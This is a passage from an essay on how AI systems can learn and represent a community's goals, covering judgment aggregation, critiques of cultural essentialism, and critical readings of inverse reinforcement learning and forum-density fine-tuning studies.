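These conditions concern what a group can do, and a group can meet them while treating its members badly. Pettit requires that members acquiesce intentionally, "if not always" voluntarily, so a congregation whose members obey because they would lose their families if they left could still qualify. A developer who has established that a community is a group agent still has to find out whether its members accept how it adopts goals.

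Pettit holds that group agents are "made, not born", and Townsend asks who makes them. A group can't choose its founders by a decision procedure it doesn't yet have. This is a practical problem in AI projects. A company that can't find a community partner may appoint an advisory board, and it then takes instructions from a body it created. A council that existed long before the project is less open to this objection.

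The wider dispute continues. In June 2026, Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, subtitled "Do Groups Really Exist?", contrasted List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals come to act together.

### Three elders and a voice model

An important argument that groups have aims of their own comes from cases where a group's majority opinions contradict each other. Suppose the village leaves the decision about the voice model to three elders. They agree that the village will release the model if, and only if, it helps children learn the language and the recordings may be shared.

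| | Does it help children learn? | May the recordings be shared? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elder B | Yes | No | No |
| Elder C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each elder applies the rule correctly. B thinks the model would help children, but also thinks the speakers never meant strangers to hear them. C sees no problem with sharing, but doubts that children learn much from a machine. Each condition has the support of two elders, but two elders oppose release.

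The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the court case this puzzle comes from. Three judges have to decide whether a contract forbade an action and whether the defendant did it. The defendant is liable only if both are true. The judges' votes follow the same pattern as the elders'. Pettit extended the puzzle to any group that needs a common position on connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) reports that legal writers have found no clear-cut answer to it.

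The elders could ask an AI system to manage requests for the model. If its developers ask the elders for reasons, they will write into the system prompt that the model helps children and that the recordings may be shared. The system will then apply the rule and release the model. If the developers ask for verdicts instead, the elders will reject release by two votes to one, and a system fine-tuned on their judgements will refuse. Both systems follow the elders faithfully but make opposite decisions. A developer who tries to be thorough by entering all three majority opinions along with the rule gives the system contradictory instructions.

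Asking for reasons is useful because reasons carry over to new cases. If someone proposes using the recordings in a course for adults, the elders' views about sharing still apply, whereas their verdict on the original model may not. But releasing the model would override two of the three elders, who may have misgivings that the two conditions don't capture. Nobody can recall a voice model once copies are circulating, so their verdict probably deserves more weight here than it would in a decision the village could reverse.

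The elders can end up in this position even if their opinions are ordinary. If each were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two conditions, regardless of what the others thought, the conflict would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 percent. In a very large group, it would arise about a quarter of the time. Real opinions aren't random, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that consulting more people would not solve the problem.

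A different voting rule won't remove the problem either. Franz Dietrich and List proved that, for sets of questions like this one, a procedure can meet four modest requirements only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that the group's answers always match those of one particular member. The procedure must accept any combination of members' opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent. It must answer every question, and its answers must be consistent. It must decide each question only by members' opinions on that question, and it must adopt any opinion that all members share.

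Groups escape by giving up one of these requirements. The elders could settle some questions first and deduce the rest, but then the order matters a great deal:

- If they vote on the two conditions first, they release the model.
- If they vote on learning and then on release, they have to conclude that the recordings may not be shared, although two of them think the opposite.
- If they vote on sharing and then on release, they have to conclude that the model doesn't help children, which again two of them reject.

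These conclusions would affect the village for some time. An AI system that had stored "the recordings may not be shared" might later refuse a local school's request for them.

The elders could also leave some questions unanswered. The system would record that they accept both conditions, treat release as undecided, and send the matter back to them. This seems the best option for an AI system when the decision can wait, because the software doesn't choose between two faithful readings of the elders' views.

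The dilemma also bears on whether groups have aims of their own. If the elders' custom is to go by reasons, the council's position is to release the model, although most of its members oppose that. Polling the elders about release wouldn't reveal this position, so a developer who wants to know it needs to learn the council's rule as well as its members' opinions. This is true even if group goals are only summaries. On that view, which may be right, nothing exists here except three people and a rule, and "the council decided" is short for "they applied the rule".

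### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Communities often have to rank several aims, not just accept or reject one. Suppose the village can pay for only one project: a language tutor for children, an AI health adviser, or a searchable archive of the recordings. Elder A ranks them tutor, adviser, archive. B ranks them adviser, archive, tutor. C ranks them archive, tutor, adviser. Two elders prefer the tutor to the adviser, two prefer the adviser to the archive, and two prefer the archive to the tutor, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the elders vote on two projects and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the project.

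The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that he thought a procedure should meet:

- It works whatever rankings the members turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
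- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the group ranking always matches.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. List (2012) describes the closely related discursive dilemma as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox.

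The problem also affects the usual methods of training language models. A reward model's scores always produce a ranking, so they can't represent a cycle. Each project in the village wins one comparison by two to one and loses another by the same margin, so a standard reward model trained on the elders' choices would give all three the same score. It would look as though the elders didn't care which project they got, though each has a definite order of preference.

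Some political theorists, following William Riker, conclude from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion, which would make the will of a tribe or a congregation an illusion too. But the theorem is about procedures that must work for every possible set of rankings, and a particular community's rankings may never produce a cycle. The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, such as whether to release the voice model.

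Majority voting among an odd number of voters can't produce cycles when their preferences fit a certain pattern. Suppose the options are to let only the speakers' families use the model, to let local schools use it as well, or to let everyone use it. If each elder has a favourite point on this scale and likes the options less the further they are from it, majority voting always ranks the options without a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the elder in the middle. According to research that the encyclopedia cites, discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to this pattern, which is one reason to let members talk before anyone records their views.

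Members can also give more information than a ranking by grading each project as good, acceptable or bad. The group can then compare each project's middle grade, a method that meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. Late in his life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But grading works only if people use the words in roughly the same way. If one elder calls a project "good" whenever it does no harm and another reserves the word for the best project of a lifetime, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. So the theorem gives a community a reason to choose its voting method carefully and to say which one it used, but no reason to think that the community has no goals.

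### Where a culture begins and ends

All of this assumes a list of members, which a council has but a culture doesn't. Many proposals for cultural AI nevertheless refer to the values of a culture. The philosopher Uma Narayan's *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures* (2000) criticises the assumption behind this, that cultures are like sealed packages, each with its own contents. Narayan argues that people draw the boundaries between cultures, often for political purposes, and that differences between ways of life don't dictate where those boundaries should go. The ancient Greeks, for example, did not think they belonged to "western culture". The label "Indian culture" is connected to the British unification of many territories into "British India", and nationalists later used it against the British.

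Anthropologists have made similar complaints about their own discipline. In *Beyond Culture*, Gupta and Ferguson (1992) object that it relies on picturing societies as disconnected from one another. Keesing, in *Theories of Culture Revisited*, finds it ironic that scholars put cultures in "separate compartments" while the boundaries between them are dissolving.

It is also hard to say who belongs to which culture. Narayan asks whether she shares a culture with every other Indian woman, and if so, what it consists of. A nurse in London might have been born in Lagos to Igbo parents, attend a Pentecostal church and be raising her children in English. An AI system that follows "her community" could follow any of several communities, which may give different advice about whether her mother should move in with her. People who disagree with most of their own culture may find allies elsewhere. Narayan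 points out that a western feminist may share more values with an Indian feminist than with conservatives in her own country.

Narayan's most serious charge concerns who decides what counts as tradition. In what she calls "selective labelling", powerful members of a society present the changes they like as consistent with their culture and the changes they dislike as betrayals of it. In one of her examples, taken from Olayinka Koso-Thomas's work on Sierra Leone, people had dropped nearly all the initiation rites and training that used to precede female circumcision because they no longer had the time or money. They kept the cutting and defended it as preserving tradition.

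A developer who asks a village's leading men to describe its traditions is likely to get a selective list. The men may count mobile phones and wage labour as ordinary village life but call a woman's choosing her own doctor a foreign idea. A model trained on the list would repeat it to every user who asked, with no sign of who had written it. Even when a community sincerely describes what makes it distinctive, some of the description may have started as an outsider's stereotype. British officials, for example, called Indian culture "spiritual" to suggest that Indians were not ready to govern themselves, and many Indian nationalists then adopted the description as a point of pride.

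This criticism counts heavily against a system presented as expressing "Indian values", but less against one that pursues a target set by a named clinic committee. The committee doesn't claim to describe a culture, and anyone can find out who sits on it. One response to Narayan is therefore to have AI systems take their goals from institutions instead of cultures. But some people are much more likely than others to end up running institutions.

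### The people who get consulted

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò uses "elite capture" to describe how a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. His essay begins with a freelance journalist who offered to hand him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind either. He was a professor whose parents had entered the United States as skilled workers. The advantages that made his life different from those of the people in the story were also why he was on the phone with her.

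Táíwò argues that meetings where people make important decisions are hard to get into, and the members of a disadvantaged group who do get in have usually had advantages that most of the group lack. They are therefore likely to differ in important ways from the people they are asked to represent. He compares the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans with advanced degrees to the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. This selection can distort the result even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

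AI projects select people in the same way. A company that wants advice from a language community will tend to find members who answer email, speak English and can attend a workshop on a weekday. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, discusses this risk for Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. He wants speakers to have real authority over how AI systems use their language, including the power to correct errors. But he warns that consultation may favour officially recognised experts, dominant varieties of the language, or people with better access to technology. He recommends recording disagreements over what counts as authentic Hakka, which developers might otherwise remove from the data as errors. His paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such problems occur.

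Táíwò thinks that people should worry less about whom to defer to in existing meetings and more about building institutions that answer to those who were never invited. He doesn't conclude that outsiders should decide for a community. His example is Flint, Michigan, where the city's water became contaminated with lead after officials switched its source in 2014. The emergency manager who led the switch was African-American, like many of the residents, but this shared identity did not protect them. An alliance with scientists who had laboratories did help. Residents gave sample kits to their neighbours, and the results showed that the state's assurances were false.

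For the village's voice model, a comparable arrangement would let any family hear what the model says in a dead relative's voice and report problems to someone who can withdraw it. This would probably show more about whether the elders represent the village than adding a fourth elder would.

### Authority in spite of disagreement

People speak for communities all the time, although these objections, taken far enough, would imply that nobody can. Tribal councils allocate land, congregations dismiss their ministers, and village committees decide who pays for the well. Members argue about these decisions and then mostly abide by them. Decisions about AI systems are new to such bodies, but there is no obvious reason why bodies that can make decisions about land could not make these too.

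Disagreement within a community does not cancel its authority. Nearly half of a country's voters may oppose the government that wins an election, but its laws still apply to them. States also have borders drawn for political reasons and citizens who belong to other groups, and rich citizens have far more influence over most governments than poor ones. Anyone who rejects a tribal council's authority on these grounds should also reject that of most states, which few critics want to do.

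The comparison with states has limits, because states don't have authority merely by existing. Lampert (2021), in *Persons, Agents, and Machines*, summarises the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's view that a state can legitimately rule free moral agents only if the state is itself a free moral agent, a test that Lampert expects most states to fail. Someone who finds this test too strict can still agree that authority has conditions. The comparison does show that disagreement alone doesn't defeat a community's claim to decide. Whether a particular council's claim succeeds depends on how it chose its members, whether anyone can remove them and whom the council listens to. It also depends on what happens to people who lose the vote, and many communities have no courts or written rights to protect them.

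A community has authority only over certain subjects. The elders can decide what happens to recordings in the village's care, but not what all speakers of the language believe or whether a woman abroad may record her own grandmother. An AI system that works for them should keep to the same limits. If a user asks why the voice model isn't available, the system can answer that "the village council decided in March not to release it," which the user can check and contest. Answering "Our people do not share the voices of the old" would present a two-to-one vote as a fact about a culture, and Elder A, for one, would have good reason to object.

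Even if a diaspora has no council, an AI system can work in its language, take its norms into account, and report how its members' opinions differ. If the system also promotes an aim, such as teaching children the language before they start school, its builders should name the association that chose that aim.

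## Can an AI system learn a community's values by observing its members?

A diaspora without a council can't tell a developer what it wants, and even a village with a clinic committee has never put most of its norms into words. Some researchers hope an AI system can instead work out what people value by observing how they behave. Nobody has to call a meeting or pay members to compare thousands of answers, and observation includes people who would never be invited to a workshop. Researchers have tried it on players' moves in a cooking game and on replies that online forums don't remove.

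### From behaviour to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and an AI agent learns by trial and error to get the highest total. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the programmer instead supplies records of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate this to revealed preference in economics, the idea that people's choices show what they want.

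Inferring a reward function is attractive because the function can apply to situations missing from the records. A program that only copies a driver's movements on one road may be useless on another, but a program that infers that the driver wants to arrive quickly without hitting anything can plan a route down streets it has no recordings of.

The University of Washington team behind the cooking game used a version called maximum entropy deep IRL, which runs in a loop:

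1. Describe each moment of the recorded behaviour by a list of features, such as where the player stands and whether she is holding an onion.
2. Set up a small neural network that turns these features into a reward. Its settings are arbitrary at first.
3. Train an agent to earn as much of this reward as it can.
4. Count how often the agent ends up in each situation, and how often the people did.
5. Raise the reward for situations that people were in more often than the agent, lower it for those they were in less often, and return to step 3.

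The correction in step 5 is a subtraction:

change in the reward for situation *s* ∝ μ_people(*s*) − μ_agent(*s*)

Here μ(*s*) is the expected number of visits to situation *s*. Suppose that in 100 opportunities, people pass an onion to another player 16 times and the agent does so 5 times. The difference is +11, so the algorithm increases the reward for passing an onion and trains the agent again. Once the two counts match, the reward needs no further correction. The agent then behaves much as the people did, and the reward function is an estimate of what motivated them.

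### Sharing onions

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist, so the team expected the Latino participants to share more. The participants played a simplified version of the game Overcooked. Each player controlled a chef and had 60 seconds to deliver as many bowls of soup as possible. For each one, the chef put three onions in a pot, collected the soup in a bowl and delivered it for 10 points.

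A second chef worked in a kitchen on the right, where the onions were much further from the stove. The player could help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this took time and so lost the player points. Players didn't know that the second chef was a computer program. Whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared as a call for help.

In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. The team cut the recordings of this round into 2,958 short traces, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when she put it down. In 476 of them, the player gave the onion away. The team then used IRL to produce one reward function from the White participants' traces and one from the Latino participants' traces. It also trained two extreme versions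 for comparison, one using only traces that ended in sharing and the other using only traces that didn't.

To compare the reward functions, the team calculated a sharing ratio (SR):

ART(τ) = [norm(r₁) + norm(r₂) + … + norm(rₙ)] / n

SR = ART(sharing) / ART(cooking)

τ is a trace with n steps, rₜ is the reward that the learned function gives at step t, and norm rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1. ART is therefore the average reward per step. If the steps of sharing an onion average 0.3 and the steps of cooking one average 0.6, the sharing ratio is 0.5. The ratio is above zero even for an agent trained never to share, because both kinds of trace include moments that any player values, such as holding an onion.

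The four agents ranked in the expected order, with the Latino-trained agent above the White-trained one and both between the two extremes. The reward functions learned from the two groups suggest where the difference lies. Both put a high value on onions in the player's own pot, which is the point of the game. If that value is set to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.08 in the White participants' function and 0.27 in the Latino participants' function. Oliveira and colleagues reasonably present this kind of inspection as an advantage, since most AI models don't allow it.

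So far, the agents had only reproduced the average behaviour they were trained on. As the paper acknowledges, an algorithm that simply copied each group's moves would have done the same. The claim that the agents had learned something like a value depends on how they behaved in new situations.

### From onions to money

The team rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, more steps in two and about the same number in one. Without further training, the reward function learned from Latino participants gave a higher sharing ratio than the other reward function in all six. But the participants had played only in the original kitchen, so the team had no human behaviour to compare these results with.

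A second test used money instead of onions. One agent starts with 5 units and another with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 unit or, one time in five, 2 units. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the second receives 2. On average, the first agent earns about 1.25 units a step and loses 1.2, while the second earns about 0.25 and also loses 1.2. At each step, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

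The agent with the Latino participants' reward values donated more often than the one with the White participants' values. Both agents tended to give when they were well off and the other agent had run out. The pattern held when the team changed the length of the game and the odds of a larger expense.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers linked onions to money by hand. They treated "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", then applied the learned values to money. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. After that, the result was close to guaranteed, since an agent that receives 0.27 whenever the other has money has more reason to donate than one that receives 0.08.

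The test shows that values learned in one task can be reused in another. But the difficult part of learning a culture is knowing which situations its members regard as alike, and in this test a person made that judgment. Someone might happily feed a stranger but never lend him money. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when it was framed in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. They also recommend having Latino and White participants play the donation game themselves, which has not been done. If the participants didn't behave as the agents predict, the agents would be culturally misaligned.

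### How much of the difference was cultural

The gap between the groups in the first round is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but it is small compared with the differences between individuals. A calculation from the paper's test statistic shows that group membership accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in sharing, and the rest is among people within the same group. An AI system that assumed a Latino user was generous because of this result would be wrong about many people.

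Some of the gap may also come from gender. Men shared more than women in the first round, an effect that the paper's appendix describes as "double the size" of the cultural one. Men made up 48 percent of the Latino participants but only 22 percent of the White participants. If the two effects add together, this imbalance would produce about a third of the raw gap. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the team accounted for gender. However, the team trained the agents on traces sorted only by cultural group, so what the "Latino" agent learned probably partly reflects the higher share of men in its data.

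The participants' behaviour also changed quickly. In the second round they played in the less convenient kitchen, and the computer-controlled chef gave onions to a random half of them. They returned to the easier side for the third round. Those who had received help now shared about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the others hardly changed. The cultural groups no longer differed significantly.

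A minute of being helped therefore seems to have changed behaviour at least as much as the cultural difference the agents had learned. The team trained the agents only on the first round. Training on the third-round moves of players who had received help would have produced a much more generous agent from the same people. In everyday life, everyone has recently been helped or snubbed, so a system that learns by observation has to distinguish a lasting value from a reaction to recent events. The agents in this experiment can't do that because their features describe only the current state of the game.

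Sharing also cost the participants nothing outside the game. Those recruited through Prolific, the largest source, received $2 for about ten minutes, and nobody's pay depended on the number of soups. Oliveira and colleagues note that the cultural difference might change if generosity cost real money.

Another problem is that the method pools everyone's moves. In the cooking game, one reward function had to fit the whole group. If a quarter of the players shared constantly and the rest never did, the pooled function would describe mild generosity, which no player showed. Players who moved more onions also contributed more traces, so quick players had more influence over their group's "values" than slow ones. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative framework by Liscio and colleagues, in which researchers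 identify the relevant values, estimate how people rank them, and only then combine the differing rankings.

Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, said in a University of Washington press release (2025) that he expected the approach to scale as the amount and variety of data increased, and that a company could use it to fine-tune a model for a culture before deploying it there. According to the release, the approach still needs to be tested with more groups, competing values and harder problems. More data would reduce the influence of a lopsided sample, but IRL has another difficulty that more data of the same kind can't remove.

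### Different reasons for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000) identified this difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper on the problem, and called it degeneracy. Any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. A function that gives zero to everything is always one of them, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested preferring a function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This produces an answer, but people's real motives need not favour what they do by a wide margin.

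Observing people for longer won't necessarily reveal their values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. Suppose that a player in a cooking game loses 3 points by passing an onion to the other chef, and that three players value the other chef's having it at 0, 1 and 2 points. None of them ever passes one, so even a million more rounds would not reveal which of them is indifferent to the other chef. If the onions are moved so that a player loses only half a point by passing one, two of the players will start sharing, and the indifferent player can be identified.

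Watching people under varied conditions can therefore reveal more about their values than watching them for longer. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed that combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity. The six rearranged kitchens would have helped with this if people had played in them.

The maximum entropy method also helps, because it assumes that people usually, but not always, choose better options. It can therefore use how often a player shares to estimate how much she values sharing. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits her behavior, since it would predict aimless wandering. But these inferences depend on the method's assumption about how people make decisions.

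Every form of IRL needs such an assumption, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The usual models treat people as pursuing their aims with some random error. Most also assume that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate. Psychologists have found that people often avoid risk and put too much weight on the immediate future. A woman in the village might plan every week to go to the clinic the next week, but keep putting it off. An algorithm that assumes consistent planning would infer that she doesn't much want to go.

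Algorithms can also be wrong about what people were able to do. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can make the inference catastrophically wrong. If the only bus to the clinic runs at a time when most women are working, few of them will go until they feel they must. An algorithm that doesn't account for the bus schedule will attribute the late visits to the women's values.

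Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an algorithm can't reliably learn people's values and weaknesses together if it has only their behaviour to learn from and selects the simplest combined explanation. Degenerate solutions will always be available, such as the conclusion that people want exactly what they already do. Ruling them out requires information from outside the behaviour, such as someone saying "we keep meaning to go earlier".

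How much this matters depends on what the AI system is for. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, though it may never recover that function. That is good enough for an AI health adviser learning from a local midwife how long to talk about the family before asking a personal question. But an adviser meant to advance the village's aims needs an accurate account of those aims, and a reward function that reproduces the right behaviour may still misrepresent them.

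### Learning from the replies a forum keeps

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) suits tasks with a clear sequence of actions, like cooking soup. Online communities mostly leave text, and *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a way to learn from it. Replies that fit a community's expectations tend to attract engagement and stay up, while others are ignored or removed. The record of these reactions could replace the preference pairs that people normally label by hand. It could also avoid the need to ask members of an eating disorder support forum to compare distressing messages, which could hurt them.

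The method first uses an existing language model to convert each reply into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers place the reply at a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Given a new post, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and collects the replies that the community accepted. It then scores each candidate reply by how closely those accepted replies crowd around it:

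score(x) = average of exp(−d² / 2σ²) over the accepted replies

Here d is the distance from the candidate to an accepted reply, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation works the same way on a line. Suppose the accepted replies lie at 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and σ is 0.5:

| Candidate | Contribution from 0 | From 0.2 | From 0.3 | Score |
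|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| At 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The method marks the candidate at 0.1 as preferred and the one at 1.5 as rejected to make a preference pair. Direct preference optimisation then trains a language model on many such pairs, as if people had marked them.

To test whether density predicts what people like, Gerard and Volkova used pairs of Reddit replies with known votes. They hid the votes, calculated the scores, and counted how often the higher-scoring reply was the one voters preferred. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For comparison, they also tested a model trained on labelled preferences.

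| Forum | Density | Model trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| AskHistorians | 72% | 74% |
| AskHR | 71% | 75% |
| AskScienceFiction | 65% | 72% |
| AskSocialScience | 64% | 80% |
| ChangeMyView | 61% | 68% |
| AskBaking | 60% | 65% |
| AskCulinary | 57% | 72% |

Density clearly contains some information about preferences, though the best result, for AskHistorians, is based on only 164 pairs. In every forum, comparing a candidate reply with replies to similar posts worked better than comparing it with a random sample of all replies, as one might expect, since a good answer to one question can be a bad answer to another.

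It is less clear what the scores measure. The pool of "accepted" replies in this test included both the preferred and the rejected replies from the training data, so density measured how typical a reply was of everything people had posted. Typical replies may do well simply because they stay on topic. Gerard and Volkova argue against a fixed bias in the method by pointing out that accuracy rises when voters agree more strongly. However, the same pattern would appear if voters dislike off-topic replies, because those replies would lose by the widest margins.

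The paper also reports that the method needs little data. In five of the seven forums, it reached 95 percent of its best accuracy with 250 pairs or fewer. This would help small communities, but 95 percent of the best accuracy can still be low. For AskCulinary, it is about 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

### Sounding like the forum

Gerard and Volkova then applied the method where no labelled preferences existed. They used posts from eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and from groups on VK, a Russian social network, that discussed an ongoing conflict. Clinicians and other experts helped them prepare the eating-disorder data. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a very small model by current standards.

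Three commercial language models judged most of the results. They preferred the density-trained model's replies to an unmodified model's in 72 to 81 percent of comparisons, and to those of a model prompted with examples from the community in 60 to 66 percent. The advantage over a model fine-tuned directly on the community's text was much smaller, at 54 to 58 percent.

The paper gives two figures for how often the density-trained model beat the fine-tuned one on the Reddit eating-disorder data. The figure is 58.8 percent in the text but 53.8 percent in the results table, where the margin of error is 3.1 points. The significance level in the text (p < 0.001) fits the higher figure better, but doesn't settle which is correct. If the table is right, the advantage is barely distinguishable from zero.

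The team checked the model judges against human experts on 200 examples. The judges agreed with the majority of experts about 78 percent of the time. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So the model judges may be about as reliable as another expert.

That question was whether a reply was relevant and authentic. A reply was authentic if it matched the community's usual tone and way of framing things. Nobody measured whether the replies would help a person with an eating disorder. In one of the paper's examples, the density-trained model responds to someone about to binge by suggesting that they pause, breathe and consider what they need. That seems kind and sensible, but a reply could be just as authentic and still do harm.

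The formula contains only distances, so it can't distinguish harmful norms from good ones. Suppose the three accepted replies in the worked example congratulate a girl for skipping dinner. A new reply congratulating her would still score 0.96, and one urging her to see a doctor, at a distance of 1.5, would still score 0.03. Training would then make the model more likely to congratulate her. Gerard and Volkova say that their method reproduces harmful norms along with good ones, and that any correction has to come from outside it. Whether an AI system should ever follow such norms is a moral question, and a system that uses only density can't detect when it arises.

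Density also reflects only those who post. Gerard and Volkova point out that silent readers and people who have left contribute nothing, though the resulting model may affect them. This could seriously distort the results for an eating-disorder forum, where some people may have left because they recovered. Members who stay but disagree may not change the outcome either. If one of them adds a reply at 1.5 and the forum accepts it, a similar candidate's score rises from 0.03 to 0.28, still below the 0.73 scored by the candidate at 0.1. The method therefore marks the similar candidate as rejected, as it would if nobody in the forum held that view.

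A few determined people can also reverse the result. If newcomers get three replies accepted at 1.5, the candidate at 1.5 scores 0.52 and the one at 0.1 scores 0.49. Gerard and Volkova warn of such manipulation through coordinated engagement or votes, especially in forums with weak safeguards.

Even when nobody interferes, the method always ranks one candidate reply above another, however bad both are. In one of the paper's examples, someone in an eating-disorder community was discussing pharmacies that make their own semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. The real reply warned that nobody could guarantee the drug's safety. Of the two machine-written candidates, the method ranked a definition of the keto diet higher. Both were so far from anything the community had accepted that the difference between their scores was noise, but training would treat it as a preference.

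Gerard and Volkova write that acceptance is not "normative endorsement or consent". They recommend treating the method as a tool for analysis, not as ready for deployment, unless the community has consented and has ways to govern the system and correct mistakes.

### Ordinary life is not a demonstration

Engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to teach a machine a task usually give it demonstrations of correct behaviour. An expert driver making a training recording, for example, drives the way she wants the machine to drive. But people going about their lives don't usually intend their behaviour as a model for others. Most women in a village might first visit the clinic in the fifth month of pregnancy without meaning to recommend that timing.

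Despite the clinic committee's target, an IRL algorithm trained on the clinic's records would probably infer that these women place little value on early visits, and more years of records would only strengthen that inference.

The main attraction of IRL is its ability to generalise, but this could make the error worse. A program that copied the records would give bad advice about when to visit the clinic. A program that inferred a general lack of interest in early medical care might also stop reminding mothers about their babies' vaccinations.

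Some behaviour does show what people think ought to happen. People scold each other, apologise, hide what they are doing, or spend money trying to change it. If a woman comes in the fifth month and apologises for being late, her apology suggests that she thinks she should have come earlier, which the date of her visit doesn't show. A system could learn from such evidence only if it recorded it. The 18 numbers that described each moment of the cooking game could not record an apology. A density score based on accepted replies also misses such evidence, because it leaves out the replies that moderators delete.

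Oliveira and colleagues compare their agents to a child growing up in a culture. Children learn a great deal by watching, but they also hear "we don't do that", see adults break their own rules and feel bad about it, and ask why. A child who could only watch might well mistake bad habits, such as shouting at other drivers, for things adults value.

People can also demonstrate their values on purpose. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together and the machine learns through imitation and teaching. A midwife could act out the conversation the committee wants women to have in the eighth week, instead of the one that usually happens in the twentieth. The committee would still have to choose the midwife and tell her what to demonstrate.

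A system could also observe a community adopting a goal, for example by reading the minutes of a committee's vote. The vote is a form of behaviour, but the minutes state the goal in words, so the system avoids most of the difficulty of inferring it from people's actions.

Stated goals are also imperfect evidence of what a community values. A committee might announce a target to please a donor and then forget it. If nobody spends time or money on the target for three years, that is some evidence that the village never held it, but the evidence is weak because people also fail to act on difficult goals they care about. An observer who sees only the inaction faces the same ambiguity as an algorithm watching a chef who never shares.

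Records of behaviour are more useful once a community has said what it wants, because they can show what is preventing it. If the clinic's records show that early visits are rare except on market days, when the buses run, the adviser can offer appointments on those days rather than infer from low attendance on other days that the women don't want to come.

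## How can a community decide and state what its AI system should do?

A clinic committee may want women to come for a first check-up in the first three months of pregnancy, but that goal won't settle some of the choices its AI health adviser faces. If the committee doesn't make these choices, the developers or the model will. For example, two women may want the last private appointment of the week, one eight weeks pregnant and living next to the clinic, the other eleven weeks pregnant and living two hours away. Another woman may say she has decided to wait, and the adviser must either drop the subject or raise it later.

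Researchers have tried several ways for a group to make such choices in a form a computer can use. Some methods ask people for numerical priorities, some for written principles, and some for reactions to particular answers.

### Turning priorities into a formula

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and canteens can't sell or use in time. A dispatcher on its staff chooses which food pantry, shelter or other organisation gets each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. Each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations, which nobody had intended. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had recently sent food to.

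*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project to build an algorithm that recommends recipients for donated food. The algorithm had to balance need against driving distance, because many donors are in wealthier areas and sending food to the nearest pantry favours those areas. The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

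Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The descriptions used factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then looked for the weights that best explained each person's answers:

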